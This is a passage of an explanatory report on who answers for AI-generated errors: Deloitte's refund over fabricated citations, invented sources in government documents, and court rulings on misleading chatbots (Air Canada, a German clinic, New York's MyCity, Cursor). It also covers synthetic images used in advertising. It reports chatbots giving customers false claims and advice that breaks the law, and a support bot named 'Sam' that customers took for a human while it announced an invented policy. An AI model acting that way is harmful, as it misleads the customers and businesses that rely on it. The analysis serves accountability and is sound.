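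Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. That is plausible for findings based on the computer code, but less so for any point that relied on a legal source nobody had read. Rishniw told the firm that the errors risked undermining "the substance and credibility" of its analysis.

### Two accounts of the checking

In its September letter, Deloitte said it had trained everyone on the team to use AI responsibly, including by checking all outputs against source materials. It said staff had reviewed the output before using it, and had corrected some errors but missed others. That statement covered the approved tools and MyAssist, but Deloitte did not clearly say whether anyone had reviewed what ChatGPT produced in the citation work.

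On 14 October the firm's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, gave the head of the employment department a different explanation. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), she accepted responsibility and wrote that the firm's procedures for reviewing and overseeing the work "were not followed on this occasion".

The accounts imply different kinds of fault. If staff carried out a proper review and missed some errors, Deloitte could argue that it took reasonable care and was unlucky, or at worst that a few people checked carelessly. If staff did not follow the review process, the firm failed to do something it already knew was necessary, and the managers who should have ensured the review was done share the fault with whoever typed the prompt.

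The October account fits the evidence better. Anyone who tried to check a citation to a nonexistent book would find that the book did not exist, and a reviewer could have caught this on any of five pages. Someone may have read the output for style and fixed whatever looked odd, which would make both accounts partly true. But that kind of reading would not have been the review that Deloitte's own training required.

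The two sides also disagreed about what Deloitte had told its client. Deloitte informed the Department of Finance that the employment department knew the "nature and cause" of the errors. Rishniw replied that Deloitte had apologised at once but had described the problem as poorly transcribed citations and "at no point" attributed the errors to AI. Rishniw asked the firm to correct its statement in writing. Deloitte later clarified that it had not initially told the department about the AI use, according to an *Australian Financial Review* article reproduced in Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). It had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

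A corrected report appeared in October, with more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes removed. Deloitte's list of changes, sent to Rishniw on 26 September, includes a new disclosure in the methodology sections about the AI tools the department had approved for analysing code. The list mentions no disclosure about the citation work, so a reader of the new report would learn only about the use of AI that had caused no known trouble.

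### The refund and the other penalties

Deloitte repaid A$97,587.11, about 22% of its roughly A$440,000 contract. CFO Dive puts the refund at US$63,000. Some reports wrongly give the refund as about US$290,000, which is the value of the whole contract. Fortune's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025) correctly uses that figure in its headline as the price of the report, but the page's web address labels it a refund.

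The repayment was the last instalment of the fee. Rishniw argued that this instalment had depended on a final report of professional quality, that Deloitte had not delivered one, and that the firm had broken its policy on disclosing AI use. The department could therefore recover the money without a special law on AI. But the amount depended largely on how the parties had divided the fee, not on the harm the errors caused. If the last instalment had been half the fee, the same argument would have supported a refund of A$220,000.

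Australian Greens senator Barbara Pocock thought the refund far too small. Her party's statement, *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), adds that the Department of Finance learned of the errors from the press and called Deloitte's behaviour "troubling" rather than unethical.

By December the partner responsible for the report was retiring. Natalie James, the head of the employment department, told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check AI output, but she did not know how many. Pocock objected that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture. The objection has some merit, since Gorton had admitted failures in both oversight and checking.

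The Department of Finance looked beyond the one report. In a letter of 27 October, described by Media Dragon, it asked Deloitte how the firm had made sure that its other work did not contain similar undetected errors. Finance also wrote to every federal agency that had engaged Deloitte in the past year, and began investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers. The investigation was still open in December, and officials said they could seek more money if it found a breach. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that Finance was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers.

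If such a review finds that a supplier fell short of the code, the government may exclude it from a tender, require it to put things right or cancel its contract, according to the Australian Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for senators' questions. In August 2024, Finance suspended the research company McNair yellowSquares from the same consultancy panel over an unrelated matter. The suspension lasted about a year, even though an independent report blamed an employee who had acted outside company policy.

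Suspending Deloitte would be much more awkward. The briefing lists several contracts with the firm worth more than A$2 million each, including one for A$9.1 million to advise the Department of Finance on property. The public might not hear about a breach, either. The finance minister reports breaches of the code to the Senate twice a year, but only for consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, and the employment department's contract was worth less than A$500,000.

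### Newfoundland and Labrador's two reports

In November 2025 The Independent, a Canadian news site, reported that a health workforce plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained fake citations. Deloitte Canada had written the plan for about C$1.6 million. The firm said AI had not written the plan but had been used "to support a small number of research citations". Deloitte corrected the citations and stood by its recommendations, according to The Canadian Press's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI*.

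The 2023 contract contained nothing about AI, so the province could not claim that Deloitte had broken an AI rule in it. It could still have argued, as Rishniw did, that false citations fall below the standard a client pays for. In March 2026, six months after Deloitte faced a demand for repayment in Australia, the provincial health department was "reviewing options related to compensation". The province's professional body for accountants was also investigating the firm, an outside check that doesn't appear in the Australian letters.

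Errors seem to have entered a second report in the same province at a different stage. In September 2025 CBC/Radio-Canada reported AI-generated errors in the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools. Anne Burke and Karen Goodnough, who wrote it, said the errors had probably been introduced within government after they submitted their draft. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* recounts that in November the education department called the AI-generated citations unacceptable and promised strict review of any AI used "within government", which appeared to confirm their account. If so, the government added errors to a report that carried two outside authors' names.

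### Documents that public bodies prepared themselves

A commission chaired by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., produced the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. Within days of its publication in May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that the report cited studies that did not exist. An epidemiologist named as an author of one of them said she had not written it. Other journalists found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the report's web links. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and released a corrected version. It did not publicly hold anyone responsible for the citations or confirm that AI had produced them.

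German researchers checked the 492 footnotes in a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and found 26 faulty. ENISA attributed the faults to human error and said that staff had used AI for minor editorial work. Deloitte had described its citation work in Australia in much the same way. People seem to take less care with AI when they think of the task as tidying up rather than research.

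At least six of the 67 sources in South Africa's draft national AI policy were invented. The news outlet News24 exposed them, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft in April 2026. Malatsi said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. He promised "consequence management", the South African government's usual term for disciplinary action. Of all these governments, South Africa's gave up the most, because it had to withdraw a whole policy rather than a footnote. But disciplining the people who prepared this draft will not catch invented sources in the next one unless the government also assigns someone to check them.

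In October 2025 West Midlands Police supported a ban on fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv at a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The force's evidence referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never happened. Members of Parliament questioned the chief constable, Craig Guildford, who denied that the force had used AI and blamed a Google search. In January 2026 Guildford corrected this in writing and said that the match had come from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot.

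The home secretary then said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days. Copilot was only part of the reason, because the police inspectorate had found other inaccuracies in the force's case for the ban. The wrong explanation to Parliament made matters worse and suggests that the force's leaders did not know how their staff were using AI. The ban also affected people before anyone caught the error, whereas most readers of a false footnote are not harmed by it.

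Newsrooms often blamed a named freelancer or reporter. In these four cases, blame fell on a formatting process, unspecified human error, officials whom the minister did not immediately name, and Guildford, the head of an organisation. Guildford was the only identified person who lost a job, and he had not typed the prompt.

### What the new contract terms cover

Australia already had model contract clauses on suppliers' use of AI before Deloitte delivered its report. The government published them on 17 March 2025, according to *Legal update no. 327* from AGS, the government's own law firm. The clauses were optional and came out nearly three months after Deloitte's engagement began, but the parties could have added such terms when they varied Deloitte's order in June 2025.

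After the Deloitte affair, the Australian Department of Finance rewrote the standard forms for its consultancy panel. An agency asking for quotes must now consent to the use of AI or refuse it. If it consents, the bidder has to say which systems it will use, how and to what extent, and how it will handle data. The resulting contract limits the supplier to AI systems that the agency has approved, and requires it to check the quality of their output and keep detailed records.

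Much of this resembles what the employment department and Deloitte had done for the computer code. They had a written proposal, an assessment and consent, but the errors came from a use the proposal didn't cover. A consent form can't ensure that a supplier discloses uses its staff consider too minor to mention.

The other terms would have put the department in a better position to demand money afterwards, but it would still have needed Rudge to find the errors. Under them, using MyAssist without approval would have breached the contract even if every citation had been correct, and Gorton's admission about the missing review would have been strong evidence of a second breach. Detailed records might also have shown what was in the "complete source list".

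An agency can also approve a system without approving every use of it. The employment department had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for code, and Deloitte used ChatGPT for citations. If an agency approves "ChatGPT" without naming a use, the supplier can argue that the approval covers both. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a law firm's commentary on the earlier clauses, notes that agencies can have individual uses approved separately. Separate approval is more work for everyone, but the requirement would have applied to Deloitte's citations.

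Australian agencies can avoid the problem by refusing AI altogether, but the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel User Guide* (2025) tells them to consider that this could make a project slower and more expensive. Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University in Newfoundland, thinks clients should assume that consultants use AI. Cooper argues that if the tools save a firm time and money, its reports should include more interviews and better-explained methods.

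According to the Australian Department of Finance's *AI in Government* (2026), the department also planned to add a clause to the government's standard contracts by the end of March 2026, stating that consultants remain fully responsible for their services whether or not they used generative AI. The clause would keep consultants from blaming AI vendors for errors. Deloitte's letters did not blame OpenAI or Microsoft, and Gorton accepted responsibility outright, so the clause may be more useful against a supplier with less reputation to protect.

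Newfoundland and Labrador acted faster, changing its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after The Independent's story, and its tender forms in January. Bidders must "fully declare all intended or potential uses" of AI. The province can refuse or modify a use, audit it later and require the supplier to switch off AI features. The right to audit is probably the most valuable part, because a declaration made at the start of a project is weak evidence of how a tired consultant will use AI just before the deadline. But the word "potential" gives firms a reason to declare everything in general terms, and the province would learn almost nothing from that.

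The tender form would not have helped with the Education Accord if the errors arose inside government, as its authors say. The province has left that problem to a separate review of its own AI practices, led by its chief information office. Barry Petten, the minister responsible for procurement, told The Canadian Press that "we're learning as we go".

Other Canadian governments' rules vary. Alberta expects companies to be able to explain their use of AI and to document it in case of an audit. Saskatchewan and Nova Scotia require openness about AI in information technology contracts, which may not cover a health workforce plan. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no such provisions when The Canadian Press asked. The federal procurement department knew about the false citations in Deloitte's earlier reports and now requires suppliers to identify any use of AI in advance, according to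 paNOW.

### Rules for officials, and a check that nobody required

Contract terms don't cover documents that officials write themselves, such as the South African policy and the West Midlands evidence. Australia also has guidance for its own staff. Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* describes the department's rules from March and April 2026 for employees and contractors who use tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT.

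IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* explains that one of the central rules bases the choice of tool on the sensitivity of the information, not the task. That makes sense for protecting secrets. But a list of published books and articles isn't sensitive, so the rule would let an official paste one into a public chatbot, which may return invented sources.

Under the plan in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, Australian agencies must also introduce compulsory AI training for all staff within a year. Training is worth having, but Deloitte had already trained every member of its team to check AI output against sources.

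None of the supplier terms described here requires the client to look up a reference before accepting a report. Outsiders found the errors in nearly all of these documents, often by looking up the references. A client would not have to check every footnote to find a problem. ENISA had 26 faulty footnotes among 492, so a random check of 50 would have had about a 94% chance of finding at least one. The South African draft had six invented sources out of 67, so a random check of 20 would have had about an 89% chance. Either check would take perhaps an afternoon. A department could do one before paying the last instalment, when it has the most leverage over the supplier, and a minister's office could do one before publishing a draft.

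A random sample would be much less useful against an error like the West Ham match, which was one false statement in a body of evidence. To catch that kind of error, someone has to look up each fact the decision depends on. A list of Maccabi's past fixtures would have been enough to catch this one.

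## Who answers when an organisation's chatbot misleads someone?

In most of the cases so far, somebody could have read the text before the public did. A chatbot on an organisation's website, however, answers visitors directly. The organisation can choose the bot's sources and instructions, test it before launch and read the logs afterwards, but no employee reads each answer before the visitor does. Organisations have used this in their defence, arguing that the bot acted on its own, that the right answer was elsewhere on the site, that the page carried a warning, or that another company built the bot.

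The two best-documented rulings on this question come from a small-claims tribunal in Canada and a higher regional court in Germany. New York City and the software company Anysphere had similar failures that did not lead to a judgment.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. But the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after the trip.

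Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and a representative quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction the day before flying home, and exchanged emails with the airline until February. An Air Canada representative admitted the bot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. The airline still refused the refund.

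In the decision that followed, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer gave rise to the duty. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, which established the loss. The main dispute was over negligence and reasonable reliance.

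Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the bot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The quoted description of the bot is Rivers's, though people often attribute it to the airline. The airline's actual argument was also odd, since companies are generally responsible for what their agents tell customers in the course of their work. Rivers held that the chatbot was just a part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a bot.

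The airline also pointed to the correct page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the bot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. This is a strong result for customers, because the bot's own answer linked to the correct page. Air Canada's last argument relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but failed because the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant text.

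Rivers awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost with a C$380 base fare plus taxes and charges. Rivers seems to have made two addition errors. The itemised prices in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, so Moffatt received C$20 too little.

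The case has had far more attention than such rulings normally get. AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, a law firm's note, describes the tribunal as an online, quasi-judicial body that handles certain claims of up to C$5,000. Its decisions do not bind the courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written material alone. Air Canada did not explain how it had built or tested the bot, so Rivers had no precautions to weigh when finding the airline careless. A company with good test records would have a better argument that it had taken care.

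Air Canada's bot may not have been generative. Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline did not tell the tribunal how it worked. The reply reads like prewritten text, with a link and the name of a form in the right places, and the representative's remark about updating the bot suggests that a person could edit its answers. Most likely, someone at the airline or a supplier wrote or approved a wrong sentence. If so, the case people cite most often about AI hallucination probably did not involve one. Rivers's reasoning also covers generated answers, because it depends on whose website the bot is part of. But a company with a generative bot can argue that nobody wrote the sentence, which Air Canada could not have done.

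### A German clinic's invented specialists

Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, made that argument before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which ruled on it on 12 May 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25). Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr Rick and Dr Nick". Neither was a *Facharzt*, or medical specialist, which in Germany means a doctor who has completed recognised further training in a field and passed an examination.

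On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered to book an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist.

A week later, a consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent the clinic a warning letter. The clinic switched the bot off at once. It then had the bot reprogrammed, adding an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* and a filter that removed the word from its answers. The clinic admitted the error, calling it a regrettable technical oversight. But it refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the false claims recurred, or to pay the €260 the association charged for the warning, so the association sued. The association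 has published the judgment on its website.

The clinic argued that the bot worked autonomously from statistical calculations, so no human decided what any single answer would say. The clinic also said nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or missing safeguards had caused the mistake. An outside firm, Curia Consulting, had developed and configured the bot and, according to the clinic, had trained it only on the clinic's own web pages and frequently asked questions, which contained nothing false about the directors. All this may well be true. As with the web search tools in the first section, a bot can have access to correct text and still give a wrong answer.

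German law on unfair competition forbids misleading "commercial acts", so the court in Hamm had to decide whether the bot's answers were acts of the clinic. The judges began with the word "conduct", which in this law includes the use of technical means. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice had held that a company was acting when its software assembled a contract from a customer's answers, even though no person helped produce the individual document. The Hamm judges thought a chatbot was similar. They conceded that the older program had drawn on passages written by people and the chatbot perhaps had not, but in both cases the company had decided to offer the software to customers in that form.

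The judges also inferred that the clinic controlled the bot from how easily it had corrected the bot after the complaint. This part of their reasoning is weaker, because blocking one word does not show that the clinic could control everything the bot might say. A bot that can't write *Facharzt* can still invent an award or a hospital post. But the judges required only sufficient influence, which almost any company has if it can write a bot's instructions or switch it off. The law firm Härting points out that companies can hardly foresee every answer and will often learn of a breach only from the faulty output.

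Because the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own acts, the clinic could not use the more lenient rules for businesses whose facilities other people misuse. Under those rules, an online marketplace, for example, is responsible for a dishonest seller only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The judges held that a chatbot, unlike such a seller, is not a third party. Sixteen days later, LG München I (2026), a regional court, likewise treated a search engine's AI summaries as the operator's own content.

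The Hamm judges added that the clinic would have lost under the lenient rules too, because it had not taken the precautions they expected. They reasoned that people considering a cosmetic procedure want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and that the clinic knew this because it advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked or had worked there. Standards are also especially strict in health care. A careful business would therefore have expected the question and realised that the bot might hallucinate an answer. Since the correction turned out to be easy, the clinic should have made it before the bot first went online. Other deployers should likewise work out what customers are likely to ask about the things that matter most to them, and make sure before launch that the bot doesn't get those wrong.

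Hiring Curia did not free the clinic from liability, because under the same statute a business is responsible for breaches by those it engages. If Curia overlooked the risk, the oversight counted as the clinic's. The court did not decide what Curia owed the clinic, which may still be able to recover its costs under their contract.

Finally, the clinic argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would in any case look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. The judges knew of no general experience to support this. They thought, without offering evidence, that a large share of consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They argued more convincingly that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers generally distrusted its answers.

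The court ordered the company to stop making the three claims and to pay the €260 with interest. Each culpable breach of the order could lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of the company's directors. The court also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, but it is unclear whether the company brought one. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's article from June, describes the case as still "on appeal". CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), an entry in another firm's case tracker, records only that the judgment was not final in June and that the court had allowed an appeal.

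### Compensation or a ban

Moffatt had to prove reliance and a loss, but the German association had to prove neither, because the law forbids misleading statements that could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The association would have won even if no patient had seen the bot's answers. No patient got any money from the case, though, and someone who had booked a treatment because of the false titles would have had to bring their own claim.

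The Canadian order, by contrast, did not require Air Canada to change the bot, and an award of C$812.02 gives an airline little reason to test one. Few customers will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, and the airline keeps the money of everyone who doesn't. A ban with a possible €250,000 fine is a much stronger incentive, but it covers only the particular claims in the lawsuit.

DLA Piper thinks courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they were not careless. This view fits the main reasoning in Hamm, where the clinic's care was irrelevant to whether the court would order it to stop. It fits Moffatt less well, because Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. Even in Germany, the fine applies only to a culpable breach, so a clinic whose filter failed despite proper precautions would have an argument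 against the fine.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its online services. The bot ran on Microsoft's AI service. The City of New York (2023) promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

In March 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that New York City's chatbot had answered ordinary questions wrongly. It said businesses could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It could not give the minimum wage, and it said landlords "are not required to accept" tenants who receive help with their rent. Quartz noted that, according to the city's own website, such discrimination has been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. New York, like Air Canada and the clinic, had the right answer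 on its own site.

The errors continued after the story came out. In the Associated Press report *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, Offenhartz (2024) found that the bot suggested an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or refusing to cut their dreadlocks. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, but should assess the damage and tell customers.

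The bot was also inconsistent. A tenants' lawyer asked it whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and it gave a flat no. Reporters then asked it the same question twice, in the same words, and both answers were very different from the one the lawyer got, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024). The city may have been changing the bot at the time, but generative systems can give different answers even when nobody has changed them, which makes them hard to test. If a bot answers a question wrongly one time in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Asking twenty times reduces that to about 12%. The precautions that the Hamm court expected therefore require more than running through a list of likely questions once.

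Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the bot online, saying that this was how people developed technology. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that improved with time. The comparison isn't very good, because an employer who follows bad legal advice may fire somebody who had a right to keep the job, which is more serious than a driver getting lost.

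City officials knew of the danger before the investigation appeared. At a panel discussion in March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up Air Canada's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." He added that the city's bot had earned people's trust. Rakesh Malhotra of Nuvalence, which worked with Kim's office on the bot, told the same panel that the office's question was always "How do we get to yes?" After the errors came out, Microsoft said it was working with city employees to make the bot's answers accurate and keep them based on official documents.

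The city's main remedy was a stronger disclaimer. The page had originally warned that the bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". Within days of the story, the city described the bot more prominently as a beta product, told visitors to double-check its answers, and warned them not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. A spokesperson for the city's technology office responded to criticism by citing the beta label and the disclaimer, according to Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024).

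When The Markup asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice, the bot said yes. That answer contradicted the disclaimer but described the bot's purpose fairly accurately. An owner who asks whether a shop may refuse cash is asking a legal question, and a person who followed the disclaimer strictly would have had little reason to use the bot. The city later narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer and required visitors to accept the bot's limits before using it.

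The bot stayed up for almost two years after the first report. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. It cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a note that the "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani's spokesperson said that a member of the transition team had seen the two newsrooms' reporting and suggested cutting the bot. The reporting therefore helped to close it, but only once a new administration was looking for cuts. The bot's cost was small compared with the $100 million that the city had spent on MyCity as a whole, which the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* found to be poorly managed.

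The Markup's follow-up articles name no business that got into trouble by following the MyCity bot's advice. An owner who did could try a claim like Moffatt's, but would have to get past the disclaimer. Much of the harm the bot could do would have fallen on workers and tenants who had never used it. A waiter whose employer kept the tips on the bot's advice, for example, could not bring that kind of claim against the city, because the waiter never relied on the bot. The waiter would have to pursue the employer.

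### Cursor's invented device policy

Cursor is an AI coding assistant, made at the time by a start-up called Anysphere. In April 2025 its users were being logged out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from a chatbot called "Sam", which said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek quotes it. The company had no such policy, and the customers who wrote in did not know that Sam was a chatbot.

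*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the story spread on Hacker News and Reddit, and how some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of Anysphere, wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy and apologised. He later explained, in comments quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, that the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and now labelled any AI reply in its email support. He said a software fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections seemed to have caused the logouts, and that the company had fixed it.

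Anysphere got out of this with little damage because its bot had invented a company rule, which the company could easily disown. Air Canada was in nearly as good a position, since it could have honoured the 90-day offer for several hundred dollars and corrected the bot, and nobody outside the airline would have heard of the case. The clinic couldn't make its directors specialists by apologising, and New York couldn't honour advice to break its own laws.

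Settling a complaint this way also leaves the next customer with no ruling to cite. Truell mentioned a refund only for the developer who had complained in public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records the reported cancellations, but no court decided whether Anysphere owed those customers anything.

The name "Sam" made the mistake worse, because a customer who thinks an employee wrote the email has little reason to doubt what it says about the company's rules. New York City proposed a rule in October 2026 that would address this. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that companies doing business in the city would have to disclose automated customer service and offer customers a person instead. They would also have to keep their systems from repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect answers. Fines would start at $525 and rise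 to $3,500 from the third violation. These amounts are small for a large company unless the city counts each customer as a separate violation. The proposal rests on the city's consumer protection law and is aimed at businesses, so it probably would not have covered the city's own chatbot.

### Which defences are left?

| Defence | British Columbia tribunal (Moffatt) | Hamm court (Aesthetify) |
|---|---|---|
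| The bot is separate or acts on its own | Failed | Failed |
| The correct page was available | Failed | Failed |
| Another company built the bot | Not raised | Failed |
| Nobody could have foreseen the error | Not raised | Failed |
| People know that AI makes mistakes | Not raised | Failed |
| The contract excludes the claim | Failed for lack of evidence | Not raised |
| The user asked a leading question | Not raised | Left open |
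| The page carried a disclaimer | Not raised | Not raised |

These results come from one small-claims tribunal and one judgment that was not yet final in June 2026. DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States at that time, although a California statute already bars the defence that an AI caused harm autonomously.

The disclaimer is the most important of the untested defences, because so many chatbots carry one. In a claim like Moffatt's, a clear warning next to the answer could make it unreasonable to rely on that answer. A link to another page would be less effective, because it looks like further reading rather than a reason for doubt. But Rivers's question about why customers should have to double-check a company's website seems just as fair when the company has told them to. In Germany, the clinic's argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes was in effect an implied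 disclaimer, and it failed. An express disclaimer would be stronger, but a court might still find that a general warning does not cancel a specific "yes" about a doctor's qualifications.

The warning's wording would probably matter as well. "May occasionally" poorly described a bot that gave wrong answers to basic questions about tips, cash and the minimum wage. A deployer that already knows its bot often gets a subject wrong would have trouble relying on a warning about occasional errors.

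Whether contract terms can override a chatbot's statements remains open because Air Canada did not supply its tariff. Another airline could produce its tariff and argue that the published terms prevail. A tribunal would then have to decide whether a customer can reasonably rely on a chatbot's account of the contract when it contradicts the written terms.

The Hamm judges did not need to rule on leading questions, because the questions to the clinic's bot were neutral. Some users push a chatbot towards the answer they want, and it seems unfair to treat the result as the company's advertising. A company that argues this will have to show what the user typed, so it has a good reason to keep its chat logs.

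## What happened when brands and campaigns published synthetic people and scenes?

Brands and political campaigns that publish synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered) usually want what the software gives them, whereas the newspapers, consultancies and chatbot owners described so far did not want the errors they published. People therefore argue about whether the synthetic media fooled the audience, whether the person shown agreed to it, or whether it was simply unpleasant.

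The Star's *High-profile gaffes surrounding AI use offer cautionary tale, in Singapore and beyond* describes how the owner of Lambency Detailing, a car services firm, spent two years using ChatGPT to write five-star reviews and posting them under the names of eight customers. One of the customers found a review in her name and complained to Singapore's consumer watchdog, which reprimanded the firm's holding company. ChatGPT did what the owner asked, and reviews written by hand would have deceived people just as badly, though they would have taken more effort.

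*Esquire Singapore* published an AI-generated interview with the actor Mackenyu without his consent. He had posed for the cover of its March 2026 issue but did not answer the magazine's emailed questions in time. The editors uploaded his past interviews to Claude and Copilot and had them generate answers to new questions. The magazine later removed fake remarks about his relationship with his late father, but defended the rest as a deliberate creative choice that suited the issue's theme. A more accurate imitation would not have answered the critics, because Mackenyu had never agreed to be imitated.

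### Pictures of things that nobody could buy

In February 2024, an events company called House of Illuminati sold tickets for up to £35 to "Willy's Chocolate Experience" in Glasgow, an unlicensed event based on *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. Its website showed dreamlike, candy-coloured scenes and promised "a paradise of sweet treats". Families arrived to find a sparsely decorated warehouse. The organisers cancelled the event on its first day, after visitors demanded refunds and somebody called the police, who said it was not a police matter.

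NBC Los Angeles' *A Willy Wonka-inspired experience ‘scam’ was so bad* reports that House of Illuminati did not say at the time whether it had used AI. The images had the strange lettering typical of image generators in those days, and one offered "a pasadise of sweet teats". Actors hired for the event thought software had written their script too. The organiser, Billy Coull, later said he wrote it himself and used AI only to check spelling, grammar and continuity. The company apologised, complained that others had let it down at the last minute, and promised everyone a full refund.

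The main problem with the pictures was that they showed an event that did not exist, which a proofreader correcting the spelling would not have fixed. House of Illuminati knew better than anyone what was in the warehouse. It could have deceived people without AI by hiring an illustrator to paint the same scenes, but AI made them very cheap to produce. Otherwise, a three-month-old company with no sets would have had few attractive pictures to show, and a careful parent might have taken that as a warning.

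Online sellers have the same temptation. In January 2026, an ad on Meta's platforms for a robot puppy called Wuffy showed puppies climbing out of a toy box, licking a hand and wagging their tails. In the voice-over, a supposed grandmother claimed the toy had fooled a neighbour who was a vet. Twenty-two people complained to Britain's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). The seller, WiggyDog, stopped running the ad but gave the regulator no evidence of what the toy looked like or could do. STV News' *‘Robot puppy’ Facebook ad banned* reports that ITV News found several other products whose buyers had received something very different from what the AI video showed.

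The food delivery company Just Eat is an exception because its AI pictures were plainly mistakes. It had been testing a tool that made images for menu items without photographs, to save small restaurants from paying a photographer. In October 2026 customers could see a miniature burger inside a sauce pot, sushi rolls filled with cheese, and wine glasses containing lumps of watermelon. A café in Belfast sold a bacon-and-egg "soda", a word for a kind of bread in Northern Ireland. The tool apparently processed "soda" as a drink and showed the breakfast in a glass of cola, according to EconoTimes' *Just Eat Says It Will Pause New AI Menu Images* (2026).

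Just Eat apologised, removed the affected images and paused the tool to improve it. In Restaurant Online's *Just Eat apologises for surreal AI generated food images* (2026), a spokesperson said that a new technology "isn't always quite right the first time". That fairly describes the image of a sausage in cola, which probably misled nobody. A convincing picture of the wrong breakfast would be worse, because the customer would find out only when the food arrived. The café is best placed to catch both kinds of error because it knows what it cooks, so Just Eat could have the café approve each image before it goes on the menu.

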